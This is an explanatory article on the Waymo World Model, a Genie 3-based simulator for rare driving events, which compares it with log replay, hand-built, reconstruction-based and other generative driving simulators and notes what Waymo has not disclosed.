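# Simulating rare events that no robotaxi has recorded: the Waymo World Model in safety testing

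## What Waymo announced, and the terms needed to follow it

A driverless car may one day meet something that no car in its fleet has ever recorded. The company that runs the car wants to know beforehand how it will behave, but it has no good way to test many such events on a real road. It can't produce a tornado on demand, and staging a wrong-way driver on a freeway would put people in danger. Companies therefore test these situations in simulation, but someone has to build a simulator that can produce an event the company has never recorded.

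The Waymo World Model is an attempt to simulate driving situations that no robotaxi has recorded. Waymo, a robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, presented it on 6 February 2026. According to Waymo, it can generate what a car's cameras and laser sensors would pick up in virtually any scene, including scenes its cars have never encountered. A rare event is a situation so infrequent that a fleet's recordings contain few or no examples of it. Engineers usually call such situations "edge cases" or "the long tail".

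### The car and its recordings

The Waymo Driver is the set of sensors, computer and software that drives a car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo fits it to different cars. For the current sixth generation, Waymo (2026) names the Ojai and the Hyundai IONIQ 5. When Waymo (2024) first described that generation, it listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars and an array of outside microphones. The fifth generation, on Jaguar cars, had 29 cameras and 5 lidars, according to Electrek.

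The car's cameras capture colour and text, so the software can tell a red light from a green one and read street signs. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, by day or night, and returns a cloud of 3D points that gives the shape and position of objects around the car. Radar tracks how fast things are moving and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that blocks a camera's view. The microphones pick up sirens.

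This makes a simulator harder to build. To test the Waymo Driver on a flooded street, it has to produce both a convincing video and a point cloud, and the two must show the floating sofa in the same place. The World Model Team at Baidu, a Chinese company that also runs robotaxis, warns in *Apollo World* (2026), a paper on its driving simulator, that if the simulated sensors disagree, the driving software may perceive something different and then act differently.

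A driving log is the recorded sensor data and movements from a real drive. Logs are valuable because they record real events, but each one contains only a single version of them, which *Apollo World* describes as "one route, one set of conditions, and one sequence of interactions". A log can't show what would have happened if the car had braked earlier or if it had been snowing.

### One cut-in, tested two ways

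Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a car suddenly cutting across three lanes of a freeway, right in front of a Waymo. Suppose the Waymo braked and avoided a collision, and the company kept the log. Its engineers now want to know how a new version of the software would handle the same driver.

They could play the log back to the new software, which is called open-loop replay. This works well until the new version does something the old one did not. If it brakes half a second earlier, the car should be a few metres further back, but the log contains no sensor data from that spot, so the software keeps receiving the view from the old position. Other road users don't adjust either, so a van behind keeps to its recorded path even if it would now hit the Waymo. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay where the traffic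 is "completely indifferent to your actions". Replay can still help with narrower questions, such as whether the new software detects the car cutting in sooner, but it can't show how the encounter would have ended.

In closed-loop simulation, the tested car's actions change what it senses next and how other road users behave. In the same cut-in, the software receives a moment of sensor data and commands the brakes. The simulator then calculates the car's new position, moves the other vehicles in response (the van might slow down or swing into the next lane), and generates new camera and lidar data from that position. The software receives this data, and the cycle repeats. Baidu's simulator works this way, sending generated sensor data to the driving software from its working robotaxis and receiving steering, throttle and brake commands in return.

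A rollout is one simulated run from start to finish. Engineers can produce many rollouts from a single cut-in, for example by making the road wet in one and the cut-in closer in another.

The drawback is that once the tested car departs from the log, the simulator has to make up camera views that were never recorded and reactions that other drivers never had. If it gets these wrong, the car may pass a test in simulation and fail in the same situation in traffic. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how the car behaves in simulation and how it would behave in the same situation on the road.

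### World models and their two rounds of training

A world model is a neural network that generates what happens next in an environment, given what has happened so far and what an agent does. The agent can be a person with a game controller, a robot, or a car's software. A world model takes each new action as an input, which closed-loop simulation requires, whereas an ordinary video generator produces a clip that the viewer's actions can't change.

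Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, released its world model Genie 3 in August 2025. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that turns a user's typed description into a scene the user can move around in. The model generates the scene at 24 frames a second, basing each frame on the earlier ones and on the user's movements. The user can also type in changes partway through, such as different weather or a new character. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes.

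That version of Genie 3 produced video without lidar and was not a driving simulator. Parker-Holder and Fruchter also list some limits that would matter a good deal for driving. The model could not reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy, and they call it an "ongoing research challenge" to accurately model complex interactions between several independent agents, which largely make up city traffic.

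Waymo turns the general model, Genie 3, into a driving simulator with a second round of training. The first round, pre-training, uses broad data, which for Genie 3 was a very large and varied collection of videos. The second round, post-training, adapts the model to one use. Waymo's post-training has to transfer what the model learned from 2D video to 3D lidar data of the kind Waymo's sensors produce.

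The elephant in Waymo's demonstration shows why both rounds of training are necessary. Videos of elephants are common, so a model can learn from pre-training what an elephant looks like and how it walks. But Waymo's vehicles have presumably made very few lidar recordings of elephants. Post-training therefore has to teach the model how solid objects in general appear in Waymo's point clouds, in the hope that this carries over to an animal the sensor has never recorded.

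### The announcement and its fourteen scenes

Waymo announced the Waymo World Model in a blog post, where it called Genie 3 DeepMind's most advanced general-purpose world model. That was true in February, but DeepMind announced a successor in October 2026 (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). The Waymo World Model generates camera and lidar data together. Waymo mentioned neither radar nor sound in the post, although the Waymo Driver uses both and relies on radar when bad weather obscures the cameras. Engineers control a scene by writing text prompts, supplying driving inputs, or laying out the road and traffic themselves.

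In an earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo divides its AI into three parts: the Driver, a Simulator in which it trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the driving. The World Model is the component of the Simulator that generates the surroundings. In the same post, Waymo wrote that "no amount of simulation" can replicate the range of situations the Driver encounters on the road when it is fully in charge.

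Most of the attention in February went to the demonstration videos. Waymo showed 14 rare scenes in three groups.

Five of them show weather and natural disasters: light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a suburban cul-de-sac under standing flood water with furniture afloat, a snow-covered street lined with palms in a tropical city, and a drive out of a raging fire.

The four scenes that Waymo labelled rare and safety-critical are much more ordinary. They show a reckless driver going off the road, a car ahead running into the branches of a tree, another car with furniture balanced badly on its roof, and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road.

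The last five are unusual things to find in front of a car: an elephant, a Texas longhorn, a lion, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and a car-sized tumbleweed.

The vehicle with a badly loaded roof is probably a more useful test for a taxi service in American cities than the elephant or the tornado that made the headlines. It is also less clear that Waymo's cars had never encountered one. Waymo said the model can generate events that are "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality" and situations "never directly observed by our fleet". These are different claims, because a fleet could have recorded a truck facing the wrong way two or three times, which is too few to learn much from. Waymo did not state which of the 14 scenes fall under which claim.

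Another video, at the top of the post, shows the Waymo Driver avoiding a vehicle driving toward it in the wrong direction. The video starts with a real logged event and then switches to generated camera and lidar data, so a rare scene doesn't have to come from a text prompt alone.

None of the 14 scenes shows a stopped school bus or a city without power, the rare situations that were giving Waymo trouble at the time. Two federal agencies were investigating incidents in Austin in which its cars had failed to stop for parked school buses, and a mass power outage had disrupted its San Francisco service in December 2025. *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by TTNews, reports that a Waymo spokeswoman declined to say whether the company had simulated either situation, but said the model "can simulate virtually any scene". Little can be inferred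 from her refusal, since a company under investigation has reasons to keep quiet, but the model's ability to simulate a scene isn't evidence that Waymo has tested its cars in it.

### What Waymo argued

Waymo makes the case for the new model in three sentences of its blog post. It writes that "most simulation models in the autonomous driving industry" are trained from scratch on "only the on-road data they collect", so such a system "only learns from limited experience". Genie 3 has already been trained on a huge and diverse set of videos, and Waymo says this broader knowledge lets the company explore situations outside its fleet's experience.

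The complaint is about the data that simulators learn from, not the data that the driving software learns from. Waymo attributed this limitation to "most" simulators in the industry, not all.

Some retellings dropped the qualifier "most". In the Bloomberg story, Waymo's own spokeswoman described "traditional" simulation models as "constrained by the on-road data they collect", without "most". Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) went further and said that until recently the industry "relied entirely" on training data from real cars and real situations. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* kept the "most".

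Waymo's statement would have been wrong if it had said "all" instead of "most", because other developers had already adapted general video models to driving through further training. *Apollo World* cites one example, Cosmos-Drive-Dreams from 2025, in its literature review. Bloomberg also reported that the British company Wayve had announced a world model for generating driving data, and that Tesla said it had built a similar simulator. A blog post is not enough to establish whether simulators trained only on driving logs are as limited as Waymo suggested.

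### A blog post without measurements

The post consists of text, videos and interactive 3D views, with no measurements of the simulator. Waymo called the output "hyper-realistic" and "high-fidelity" but gave no figures for either claim, and did not say how often generated scenes go wrong. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the company had shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo also did not report how well the Waymo Driver did in the 14 scenes; the video captions only name the situations.

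The videos do show that the model can produce a flooded cul-de-sac that looks right to a human viewer, at least in one clip that Waymo chose to publish. A test engineer would also need to know how often it does so, and whether the simulated lidar data is realistic enough for the Waymo Driver, which is more sensitive to errors in a point cloud than any human viewer.

Waymo seems not to have published a technical report on the World Model since its February blog post. *Apollo World*, which Baidu's team published in November 2026, names the Waymo World Model as one of the two systems most relevant to its own, but the blog post is the only source for it among the paper's roughly 150 references. *Apollo World* includes measurements of Baidu's system. For example, to test the part that reconstructs real streets, the team held back every other frame of ten recorded drives and checked how closely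 the simulated camera images and lidar returns matched the real ones. Waymo has published no comparable check of its World Model.

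## Why simulators trained on driving logs miss rare events

When Waymo announced its World Model, its cars had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles. Even that much driving contains few examples of a sufficiently rare event. The expected number of recordings is the event's exposure rate (how often it occurs per mile of real driving) multiplied by the miles driven. If a hypothetical event happened once every 50 million miles, the fleet would record it about four times. If it instead happened once every billion miles, the expected number would be 0.2, and the chance that the logs contained no example would be e^(−0.2), or about 82%.

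A simulator trained only on these logs has few or no examples of such an event to learn from. This is Waymo's core argument, and the arithmetic supports it. But engineers can build driving simulators in several other ways, some of which involve no learning from logs. How much the argument proves depends on what each kind of simulator can produce when an engineer needs a scene with an elephant or a tornado.

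### Replaying logs and changing the traffic

Waymo's simulator Carcraft began as a way to play back scenes that its cars had driven through. By 2017, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, engineers could turn a single recorded manoeuvre, such as one car cutting off another on a roundabout, into thousands of variations, a method they called "fuzzing". For a four-way stop, an engineer set a range for each variable, such as when a cyclist arrived and how fast the cars were going, and the program ran the combinations. One four-way stop in the article produced 800 scenarios. Engineers could also add road users that had not been in the original scene.

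Carcraft could probably have simulated an elephant with little effort, because most of its runs skipped object recognition. The simulator gave the driving software each pedestrian's position directly, rather than camera images or laser points to interpret, and an engineer could presumably have added an elephant the same way. Such a test can show whether the car stops for a large, slow object in its lane, but it leaves out the hardest part, which is detecting the elephant. A tornado is harder to simulate this way, because most of its effects on a car (dust over the sensors, flying debris, wind pushing the vehicle sideways) can't easily be represented as a labelled object on a map.

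This was partly a choice about where to put effort. When The Atlantic's reporter asked about oil slicks, weird birds and sinkhole-sized potholes, Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's vice president of engineering, said the team could simulate them. But he asked "how high do you push the fidelity of the simulator along that axis", and suggested that physical tests might be more worthwhile for some of them.

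Simulation City, which Waymo introduced in 2021, did more to simulate the sensors. Waymo's article *Simulation City* shows simulated lidar point clouds and describes raindrops on the sensors and glare from a low sun. The system drew on more than 20 million autonomous miles, federal crash data, and studies that record ordinary people driving. It can choose what happens in a scene by sampling at random from a statistical distribution of real-world behaviour.

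Waymo gives the example of a driver tailgating its car at an intersection. In most simulations the tailgater brakes in time, so engineers run many variations to find the ones where the tailgater is distracted and doesn't. Waymo said this could create risky situations that the Waymo Driver had never encountered. In this example, at least, the rare event is an unlucky combination of familiar things. Running more variations doesn't help much with an elephant, because its probability is roughly zero in a distribution based on American traffic.

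### Building the world by hand

An engineer can also build a street without logs by using a game engine, the software that draws the 3D worlds of video games. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) presented a free research simulator of this kind. Digital artists made its contents from scratch. The first release had 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models, which the team used to create two towns with a total of 4.3 kilometres of road.

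CARLA can simulate events that no car has recorded. For *AnoVox*, Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) added 178 strange objects to it, including 33 animals, household furniture and several large flying objects such as a hot air balloon. They then recorded camera and lidar data as a simulated car drove through the scenes.

The drawback is that someone has to make each object. For an elephant, an artist has to model the body and skin, then add a skeleton so that the animal walks instead of sliding along the road. A programmer has to decide what it does when a car approaches. The simulator can calculate where each lidar pulse hits the model's surface, but the strength of the return depends on the material, so someone also has to supply a value for elephant hide. The team then has to repeat this work for the lion. Bogdoll and colleagues collected and processed their objects manually, and sometimes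 had to position the largest ones by hand.

Realistic movement can also be hard to simulate. *SENSE-VAD* (2026), a project on detecting abnormal events in driving video, staged scenes such as bag thefts in one version of CARLA. For a scene with a dog, it had to switch to a newer version whose animal skeletons allowed more realistic movement.

A tornado would take much more work to simulate than a dog. CARLA originally offered nine weather conditions, which differed in cloud, rain and puddles. A convincing tornado needs moving dust and debris that block the cameras and scatter the laser pulses, as well as wind that pushes vehicles around. Programmers could build all this, but it would take a whole project to produce one scene.

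In return, the engineer gets exact control over what happens. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used this control to test seven driving models on situations missing from standard CARLA. The test had 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but the second had one change, such as an animal in place of a crossing pedestrian. On average, the models' success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes.

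In one scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models had near-perfect scores on the ordinary version of this scenario but scored zero with the wall. One of them had lidar, which can detect a wall regardless of what is printed on it, but that model still didn't react.

Presumably no fleet has ever logged such a wall, and the researchers created it without a video model. Hand-built simulators can therefore produce events that no car has recorded. A car's behaviour in these simulators may not predict its behaviour on a real street, and Gerstenecker and colleagues say they do not argue that their results transfer directly to real-world deployment.

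### Reconstructing a street from recordings

Artist-made streets look artificial, so some developers let a computer build the 3D scene from recordings of a real one. A common method is 3D Gaussian splatting. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D and 4D World Modeling*, describe the scene as a set of Gaussians, which are in effect soft, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, a shape and a colour. To draw one pixel, the program follows the line of sight out from the camera and blends the blobs along it, nearest first:

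C = Σᵢ cᵢ αᵢ Πⱼ₍ⱼ<ᵢ₎ (1 − αⱼ)

C is the colour of the pixel, cᵢ is the colour of blob i, and αᵢ is how opaque that blob is along this line. The product is the share of light that gets past the blobs in front of blob i.

The program draws the scene from every position where a camera took a picture, compares each drawing with that picture, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the drawings closely match the recordings. Neural radiance fields, a slightly older method, store the scene in a neural network that returns a colour and a density for points along the line of sight. The program then blends these colours and densities in much the same way.

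Reconstruction can also cover lidar. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on NVIDIA's driving simulator, cites NeuRAD, a system that models how a laser beam widens with distance and how some pulses never return. As long as the simulated car stays close to the recorded route, the reconstruction reproduces a real street and generates data close to what the real sensors would record.

The simulation can go wrong when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. Suppose the recording car drove past a parked van in the right-hand lane. Its cameras saw the back and one side of the van, but never the pavement hidden behind it. The blobs there can be missing or the wrong colour without making any drawing worse, so the fitting process doesn't correct them. If the simulated car takes a different path, these errors may appear in its camera images.

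Even surfaces that the cameras recorded can be reconstructed incorrectly. A car driving along one lane photographs the street from positions that lie nearly on a line, and a blob at slightly the wrong distance may look fine from those positions. From two metres to the side, it no longer lines up with its neighbours. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists the results as blur, ghosting, missing content and floating pieces of geometry. Waymo makes the same point about Gaussian splatting in its announcement, blaming the breakdown on missing observations.

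NVIDIA compared OmniDreams with NuRec, its reconstruction-based simulator. The team let driving models steer in closed-loop simulation, saved the routes, and replayed each one through both simulators. They then grouped the videos by how far the car had strayed from the recorded route and measured how closely each group resembled real footage. The two simulators were comparable close to the recorded route, but farther away NuRec's realism fell sharply while OmniDreams stayed much more realistic. NVIDIA had an interest in promoting OmniDreams, its newer system, but it also makes NuRec, and the result is what one would expect from the fitting process.

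The right response to a rare event may be to swerve or turn around, which takes the car off the recorded route at the most important moment.

A reconstructed street contains an elephant only if one was there when the street was recorded. An engineer can insert a 3D model of an elephant, but someone has to build that model by hand, as in CARLA. A tornado would change the light and set much of the scene moving, and a reconstruction has no recordings of the street in that state.

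Reconstruction does have one practical advantage. NVIDIA acknowledges that a simulator that generates video needs far more computing power.

### Generating scenes after training on driving video

A generative model learns from many drives what streets tend to look like and how traffic moves, rather than storing one street. According to NVIDIA's report, DriveGAN (2021) was the first controllable system of this kind trained entirely on real driving logs. The British company Wayve followed with GAIA-1 in 2023 and GAIA-2 in 2025. Both let an engineer control the weather, the other road users and the car's own movement, and GAIA-2 generates views from several cameras around the car.

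A model like this handles the parked van better. If the simulated car changes lanes and the pavement behind the van comes into view, the model generates a plausible pavement, because it has learned from thousands of others. The generated pavement may differ from the real one, but for many tests the difference hardly matters.

A simulator trained only on driving logs can't accurately generate an elephant if the logs contain none. It has never learned the animal's shape or how it walks, so it would probably produce something closer to its training data, such as a cow or a grey van. It might generate a tornado's dark sky and heavy rain, which appear in driving video, but not the funnel.

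Training sets also tend to be much smaller than a large fleet's total driving, so they are even less likely to include a rare event. GenAD, a video predictor from 2024, trained on more than 2,000 hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 2,000 hours is 60,000 miles. If those hours were picked at random, the chance of including an event that happens once every 50 million miles would be about 0.12%.

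Developers select training clips deliberately. For OmniDreams, NVIDIA removed repetitive clips such as straight highway driving, then searched its archive for rare weather, construction zones and other conditions that ordinary driving data under-represent, and gave those clips more weight in training. This helps with rare events that are in the archive, but it can't supply footage of an elephant if the archive has none.

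### Starting from general video

One remedy is to train the model first on general video, which includes elephants and other things that driving logs rarely contain, and then adapt it to driving. Waymo did this with Genie 3. NVIDIA did it earlier with Cosmos, a family of world models that it released in 2025 for robots and vehicles.

The clearest precedent is *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, also from 2025, which adapted Cosmos to generate synthetic driving data. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, these data improved the training of other models that detect objects or drive. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* also cites the earlier paper when it gives a mattress on top of a car as an example of the unusual objects such models can generate. Waymo's demonstration of a car with furniture balanced on its roof came the following year.

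*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* produced training data, whereas Waymo presented a simulator that responds to the car's actions. NVIDIA released OmniDreams, its closed-loop simulator built on Cosmos, in June 2026, four months after Waymo's announcement. So NVIDIA adapted a general video model to driving before Waymo did, but *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* doesn't show that anyone had tested a driving system inside such a model before February 2026.

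For OmniDreams, NVIDIA used 16,600 hours of driving video to adapt Cosmos to the cars' cameras, and a more carefully labelled set of 4,944 hours for the later stages. The drives came from 15 countries. Waymo has not published the corresponding figures for its World Model.

General pre-training was not enough for NVIDIA's OmniDreams to simulate uncommon animals reliably, though. The model generates each frame to match a simplified map of the scene, in which every moving road user has a 3D box. The simplest way to add an uncommon animal was to edit it into the first frame and let the model continue from there, but this often produced visual artefacts and inconsistent movement because the map had no box for the animal. NVIDIA then trained another version with the boxes of moving objects randomly deleted, so that the model had to work out their movement from earlier frames. In the examples NVIDIA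 shows, the inserted objects then moved plausibly.

Adapting the model to driving had made it rely on boxes, which interfered with what it had learned earlier. Waymo hasn't reported whether it had a similar problem with its simulated elephant.

### How much of Waymo's argument holds

Waymo is right that neither reconstruction nor models that learn only from driving video can produce an object that was never in front of the cameras. Recording rare events by driving more is slow, because a fleet has to drive about 700 million miles to have a 50% chance of recording an event that occurs once every billion miles.

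Waymo's argument is weaker against hand-built simulators such as CARLA, because it concerns simulation models "trained from scratch" on road data. An engineer can add an elephant to CARLA without any recording of one. The objections to CARLA must therefore be that building scenes by hand takes too much labour and that the results look artificial. Both are serious problems for a company that wants hundreds of different rare scenes, but Waymo has published no figures for either.

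Starting from general video gives Waymo no advantage over NVIDIA, because NVIDIA's Cosmos does the same. Any lead would have to come from something else, such as the quality of Genie 3 or the logs Waymo used for post-training.

Waymo (2020) wrote in its safety report that its engineers could build "entirely synthetic scenarios that we've never encountered in the real world", so the claim in Ars Technica that the industry had relied "entirely" on real-world training data is wrong. The engineers also staged rare events at a private test track, where people jumped out of canvas bags and portable toilets in front of the cars. Waymo (2022) also lists police accident databases and crashes recorded by other people's dashcams as sources for its test scenarios.

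These examples concern testing, while Ars Technica's sentence was about training, but simulation has been used for training too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained two driving models on CARLA's artificial streets in 2017, and Waymo listed training new models among its uses of simulation in 2021. Ars Technica could fairly have written that the industry relied heavily on real driving data.

### What general video leaves out

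A model that has learned from general video how elephants look and walk saves artists and animators most of the work of simulating one, and it can do the same for tornadoes.

A model trained on online video learns from what people choose to film, which is an unrepresentative sample of the world. People film elephants in zoos and on safari, usually when the animal is calm, and rarely from a car driving towards it at 40 miles an hour. They usually film tornadoes from a distance. Hardly anyone films a broken-down truck facing the wrong way unless something dramatic happens next. The model may therefore simulate spectacular events better than mundane but dangerous ones, and may make the mundane ones more dramatic than they are. How often an event appears in online video is also a poor guide to how often cars encounter it on the road.

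Typical motion is also easier to learn than the physical interactions that a collision test depends on. The *SENSE-VAD* researchers tried two general video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 3, before they settled on CARLA. They report that the generators broke the laws of physics unpredictably in complex scenes with several people or vehicles. The generators' content rules also prohibited child characters, so they could not be used to simulate a child running into the road. When the researchers used Cosmos Transfer, another NVIDIA model, to make their CARLA scenes look more realistic, it spoiled the physical interactions. *SENSE-VAD* reports these problems in a few lines, without measurements, and none of the three models is the one Waymo uses.

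Ordinary video also lacks reliable distances. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z appears in the picture with height

h = f × H / Z

where f is the focal length of the lens. An elephant three metres tall at 30 metres is therefore exactly as tall in the picture as one of six metres at 60 metres. A person knows that elephants don't grow to six metres, and a model can learn typical sizes too. But online clips rarely come with the focal length or a measured distance, so the model has little against which to check its guess. An error of a few metres would be invisible to someone watching the video, and could decide whether a braking car stops in time.

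Lidar measures that distance directly, but Waymo has to add lidar in post-training, presumably using recordings from its own cars. The World Model's lidar output therefore still depends on the limited experience that Waymo criticises in other simulators.

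## How a prompt becomes camera and lidar data

Waymo has described the inputs and outputs of its World Model but has said very little about how the model turns one into the other. DeepMind has published more about Genie 3, and other developers have published the designs of driving simulators that do much the same job. Their papers show which problems such a model has to solve and how some engineers have solved them, but not how Waymo's model works.

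### Genie 3 makes one frame after another

Genie 3 generates 720p video (1280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second, so it has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame from the user's latest movement and the earlier frames.

The model keeps a tree in place by referring to earlier frames and drawing the tree there again, rather than by building a 3D street as Gaussian splatting does. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this memory lasts about one minute, and show trees beside a building that go out of view and come back unchanged. A car at 30 miles an hour covers half a mile in that time, so the memory is long enough for most encounters on a road. If the car takes longer than that to drive around the block, a house it passed earlier might look different when it returns.

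Each frame builds on earlier ones, so small mistakes accumulate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this makes generating video frame by frame harder than generating a whole video at once. They also warn that legible text often appears only if the user's description includes it. An engineer who wants a "Road closed" sign may therefore have to type those words, and nearby street names could still be illegible.

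*HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on another driving world model, identifies two more gaps in Genie 3 and similar models. They mostly produce a single first-person view, and their movement has no fixed scale, so pressing "forward" moves the user forward by an unknown number of metres. A robotaxi needs several camera views that agree with each other, and a braking test needs distances in metres. Waymo's post-training presumably had to add both, along with the lidar.

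### What Genie 4 changes

DeepMind previewed Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it uses two other Google models. Gemini Omni, a video generator, helps make the scene look realistic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, a reasoning model, keeps the frames consistent with one another. DeepMind's staff say that Gemini also breaks a goal into steps and checks the incoming frames to confirm that each step has happened. This might help simulate a chain of events in a driving scene, such as a truck losing its load and the car behind it swerving.

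Genie 4 also generates sound, which could be useful for a car that listens for sirens. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists most of the same limits as the Genie 3 announcement, including difficulty with several independent agents and with real places. It gives a continuous session as "around a minute", down from a few minutes in the Genie 3 announcement. Details can drift, more noticeably as a simulation runs longer or after several complex edits.

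Waymo named Genie 3 in its announcement and doesn't appear to have said whether it uses Genie 4. Switching would probably mean repeating much of the post-training.

### Three controls and the questions they answer

Waymo describes three controls for the World Model, each suited to a different kind of test. Driving action control makes the scene follow a given set of driving inputs. Testers can use it to simulate what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Waymo's example is testing whether the Waymo Driver could safely have driven more confidently in a situation where it yielded. In closed-loop simulation, the driving software supplies the inputs instead of an engineer.

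Scene layout control lets an engineer change the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. The engineer can test, for example, whether the car would have coped if a cyclist had arrived two seconds earlier, or if there had been one fewer lane at the junction. Unlike in most Carcraft runs, the driving software also has to detect the cyclist in the simulated sensor data.

Language control changes the time of day or the weather, or creates an entire scene from a description. Engineers can use it to test whether an encounter that the car handles at noon goes wrong at night or in fog. Waymo also used it to produce the elephant and its other rare scenes. Waymo calls it the most flexible of its tools, but it is probably the least exact. The word "foggy" doesn't specify whether visibility is 200 metres or 40, and a test engineer would want to know the distance at which the car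 starts to fail.

Waymo doesn't explain how its model learned to follow these controls, but *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes one way to train a simulator to do this. For language, NVIDIA had another AI model caption the training videos, describing the scenery, weather, traffic and driving. The captions were roughly 40, 80 or 200 words long, so that the simulator would work with both short and long prompts. During training, the simulator learned which words go with which pictures.

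Layout control relies on the simplified map of lane lines and boxes that each OmniDreams frame has to match. The simulator draws this map from each camera's position, so the car's own movement also reaches OmniDreams through the map. If the car brakes, the simulator draws the lines and boxes from slightly further back than it would have otherwise.

HelloWorld takes the car's movement, measured in metres and angles, as a separate input from the layout, so an engineer can change either the route or the layout without touching the other. HelloWorld also trains its model with one of the two inputs missing, so that it still works when an engineer supplies only the other.

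### Starting from somebody else's video

The World Model can also convert an ordinary video, such as phone or dashcam footage, into the data the Waymo Driver's sensors would have produced in the same scene. Waymo can then test how the car would perceive a real place or event that somebody else filmed. Waymo's examples show drives in Norway, Arches National Park and Death Valley. Waymo says the method gives "the highest degree of realism and factuality" because the simulation comes from actual footage.

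A simulation made from dashcam video can be faithful only to what the camera recorded. A dashcam usually has one lens, pointing forward, so the model has to invent most of what lies beside and behind the car. It also has to estimate every distance that a lidar would have measured.

Three months after the announcement, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) published *Sensor2Sensor*, a method for this kind of conversion. Most of the team worked at Waymo, and several are also credited on the World Model. Sensor2Sensor is a separate model, so its details may not apply to the World Model, but it shows how some of the same people approach the problem.

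To train such a converter, a developer needs dashcam videos paired with full sets of robotaxi sensor data from the same moments. Hardly any such pairs exist, so Wang and colleagues made artificial dashcam videos from about 100,000 ten-second clips in robotaxi logs. They reconstructed each scene with a form of Gaussian splatting that handles moving objects, then rendered it as a dashcam would have seen it. They varied the lens, mounting height and angle to imitate cheap cameras that drivers had stuck on slightly crooked. They then paired each video with its real sensor log and trained the model to turn the dashcam view into eight camera views and the data from the roof lidar.

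Wang and colleagues criticize scenes that a model invents from scratch, writing that such data often show "non-physical dynamics" and "low sensor fidelity", which make them unsuitable for validating a driving system. They cite two papers from other groups here, not the Waymo World Model. But Waymo's elephant and tornado scenes are also invented, and the criticism comes from people who helped build the model that generated them. They argue for using dashcam footage because the events in it really happened, so nobody has to ask whether they were plausible.

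### Longer runs with less computing

Some encounters take a while to play out, such as Waymo's example of two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane. Waymo says that longer simulations are harder to compute and to keep at a stable quality, and that a more efficient variant of the World Model handles them with a "dramatic reduction in compute". With this variant, an engineer can test whether the car gets all the way through a situation as well as whether its initial reaction is sensible.

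Waymo's four videos of the variant show fairly ordinary driving, such as passing a stopped vehicle on a freeway and climbing a steep street past motorcyclists. None shows an animal or a natural disaster. Elsewhere in the post, in the caption to a video of a wrong-way driver, Waymo describes an efficient version as running in real time. Waymo doesn't say how long any version can run before the scene becomes incoherent, or how much realism it gave up to reduce computation.

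### What Waymo has not disclosed

Waymo hasn't published the size of the World Model, the data it used for post-training, or how the model produces lidar data. The announcement also omits the number of cameras, the resolution, the frame rate, the error rate and the cost of a simulated mile. A company has commercial reasons to keep such details private, but without them, outsiders can't judge how many rare-event tests Waymo can afford to run or how many generated scenes its engineers have to throw away.

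The model's output doesn't include radar data, and Waymo hasn't said whether it calculates that data separately, using the positions of the objects in the scene, or runs these tests without it. The difference would matter most in scenes like the fire and the tornado, where smoke or dust blocks the cameras.

Waymo also doesn't say what determines how the other road users react. The World Model might do everything in one network, as Genie 3 does, or a separate traffic simulator might move the vehicles and pass their positions to the World Model as a layout.

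### Moving the traffic separately

Baidu's simulator uses one component to control where every road user goes and another to generate the sensor data. This way, a video model doesn't have to simulate how several drivers respond to each other, which DeepMind lists as an unsolved problem for Genie 3 and Genie 4.

*Apollo World* describes the traffic model, in which every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian has a goal position and heading. At each step, the model uses all road users' recent movements, the map, the obstacles and the tested car's latest action to pick each road user's next movement. It picks from a set of 2,048 short motions for that road user's category. If a movement fails checks for problems such as collisions or vehicles leaving the road, a simpler planner can take over for that road user.

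Baidu took the motions in the vocabulary from its own driving logs, so the traffic model has the limitation that Waymo criticises in other simulators. A camera model with broad pre-training may be able to generate a realistic walking elephant, but a traffic model built this way has no elephant movements to choose from.

Baidu also trained the traffic model with heavy penalties for collisions. This stops simulated drivers from crashing for no reason, but real drivers sometimes do, and a rare-event test may depend on such a crash. According to the paper, engineers can edit a road user's goal or select more aggressive behaviour, which would help simulate a reckless driver.

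### Keeping several cameras consistent

If the model generated each camera's video independently, a red van might turn blue as it moved from the front camera's view to the left camera's. The usual remedy is attention, an operation that lets each part of a neural network's data use information from other parts. While the model generates the left view, it can use what it is generating for the front view.

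The computation this takes grows quickly. Four cameras over 100 moments give 400 views, and if all 400 draw on one another, the model has to make 400 × 400 = 160,000 comparisons. In OmniDreams, each view draws only on the same camera's past views, which takes 4 × 100 × 100 = 40,000 comparisons, and on the other cameras' views at the same moment, which adds 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600. The total is 41,600, about a quarter of the original number.

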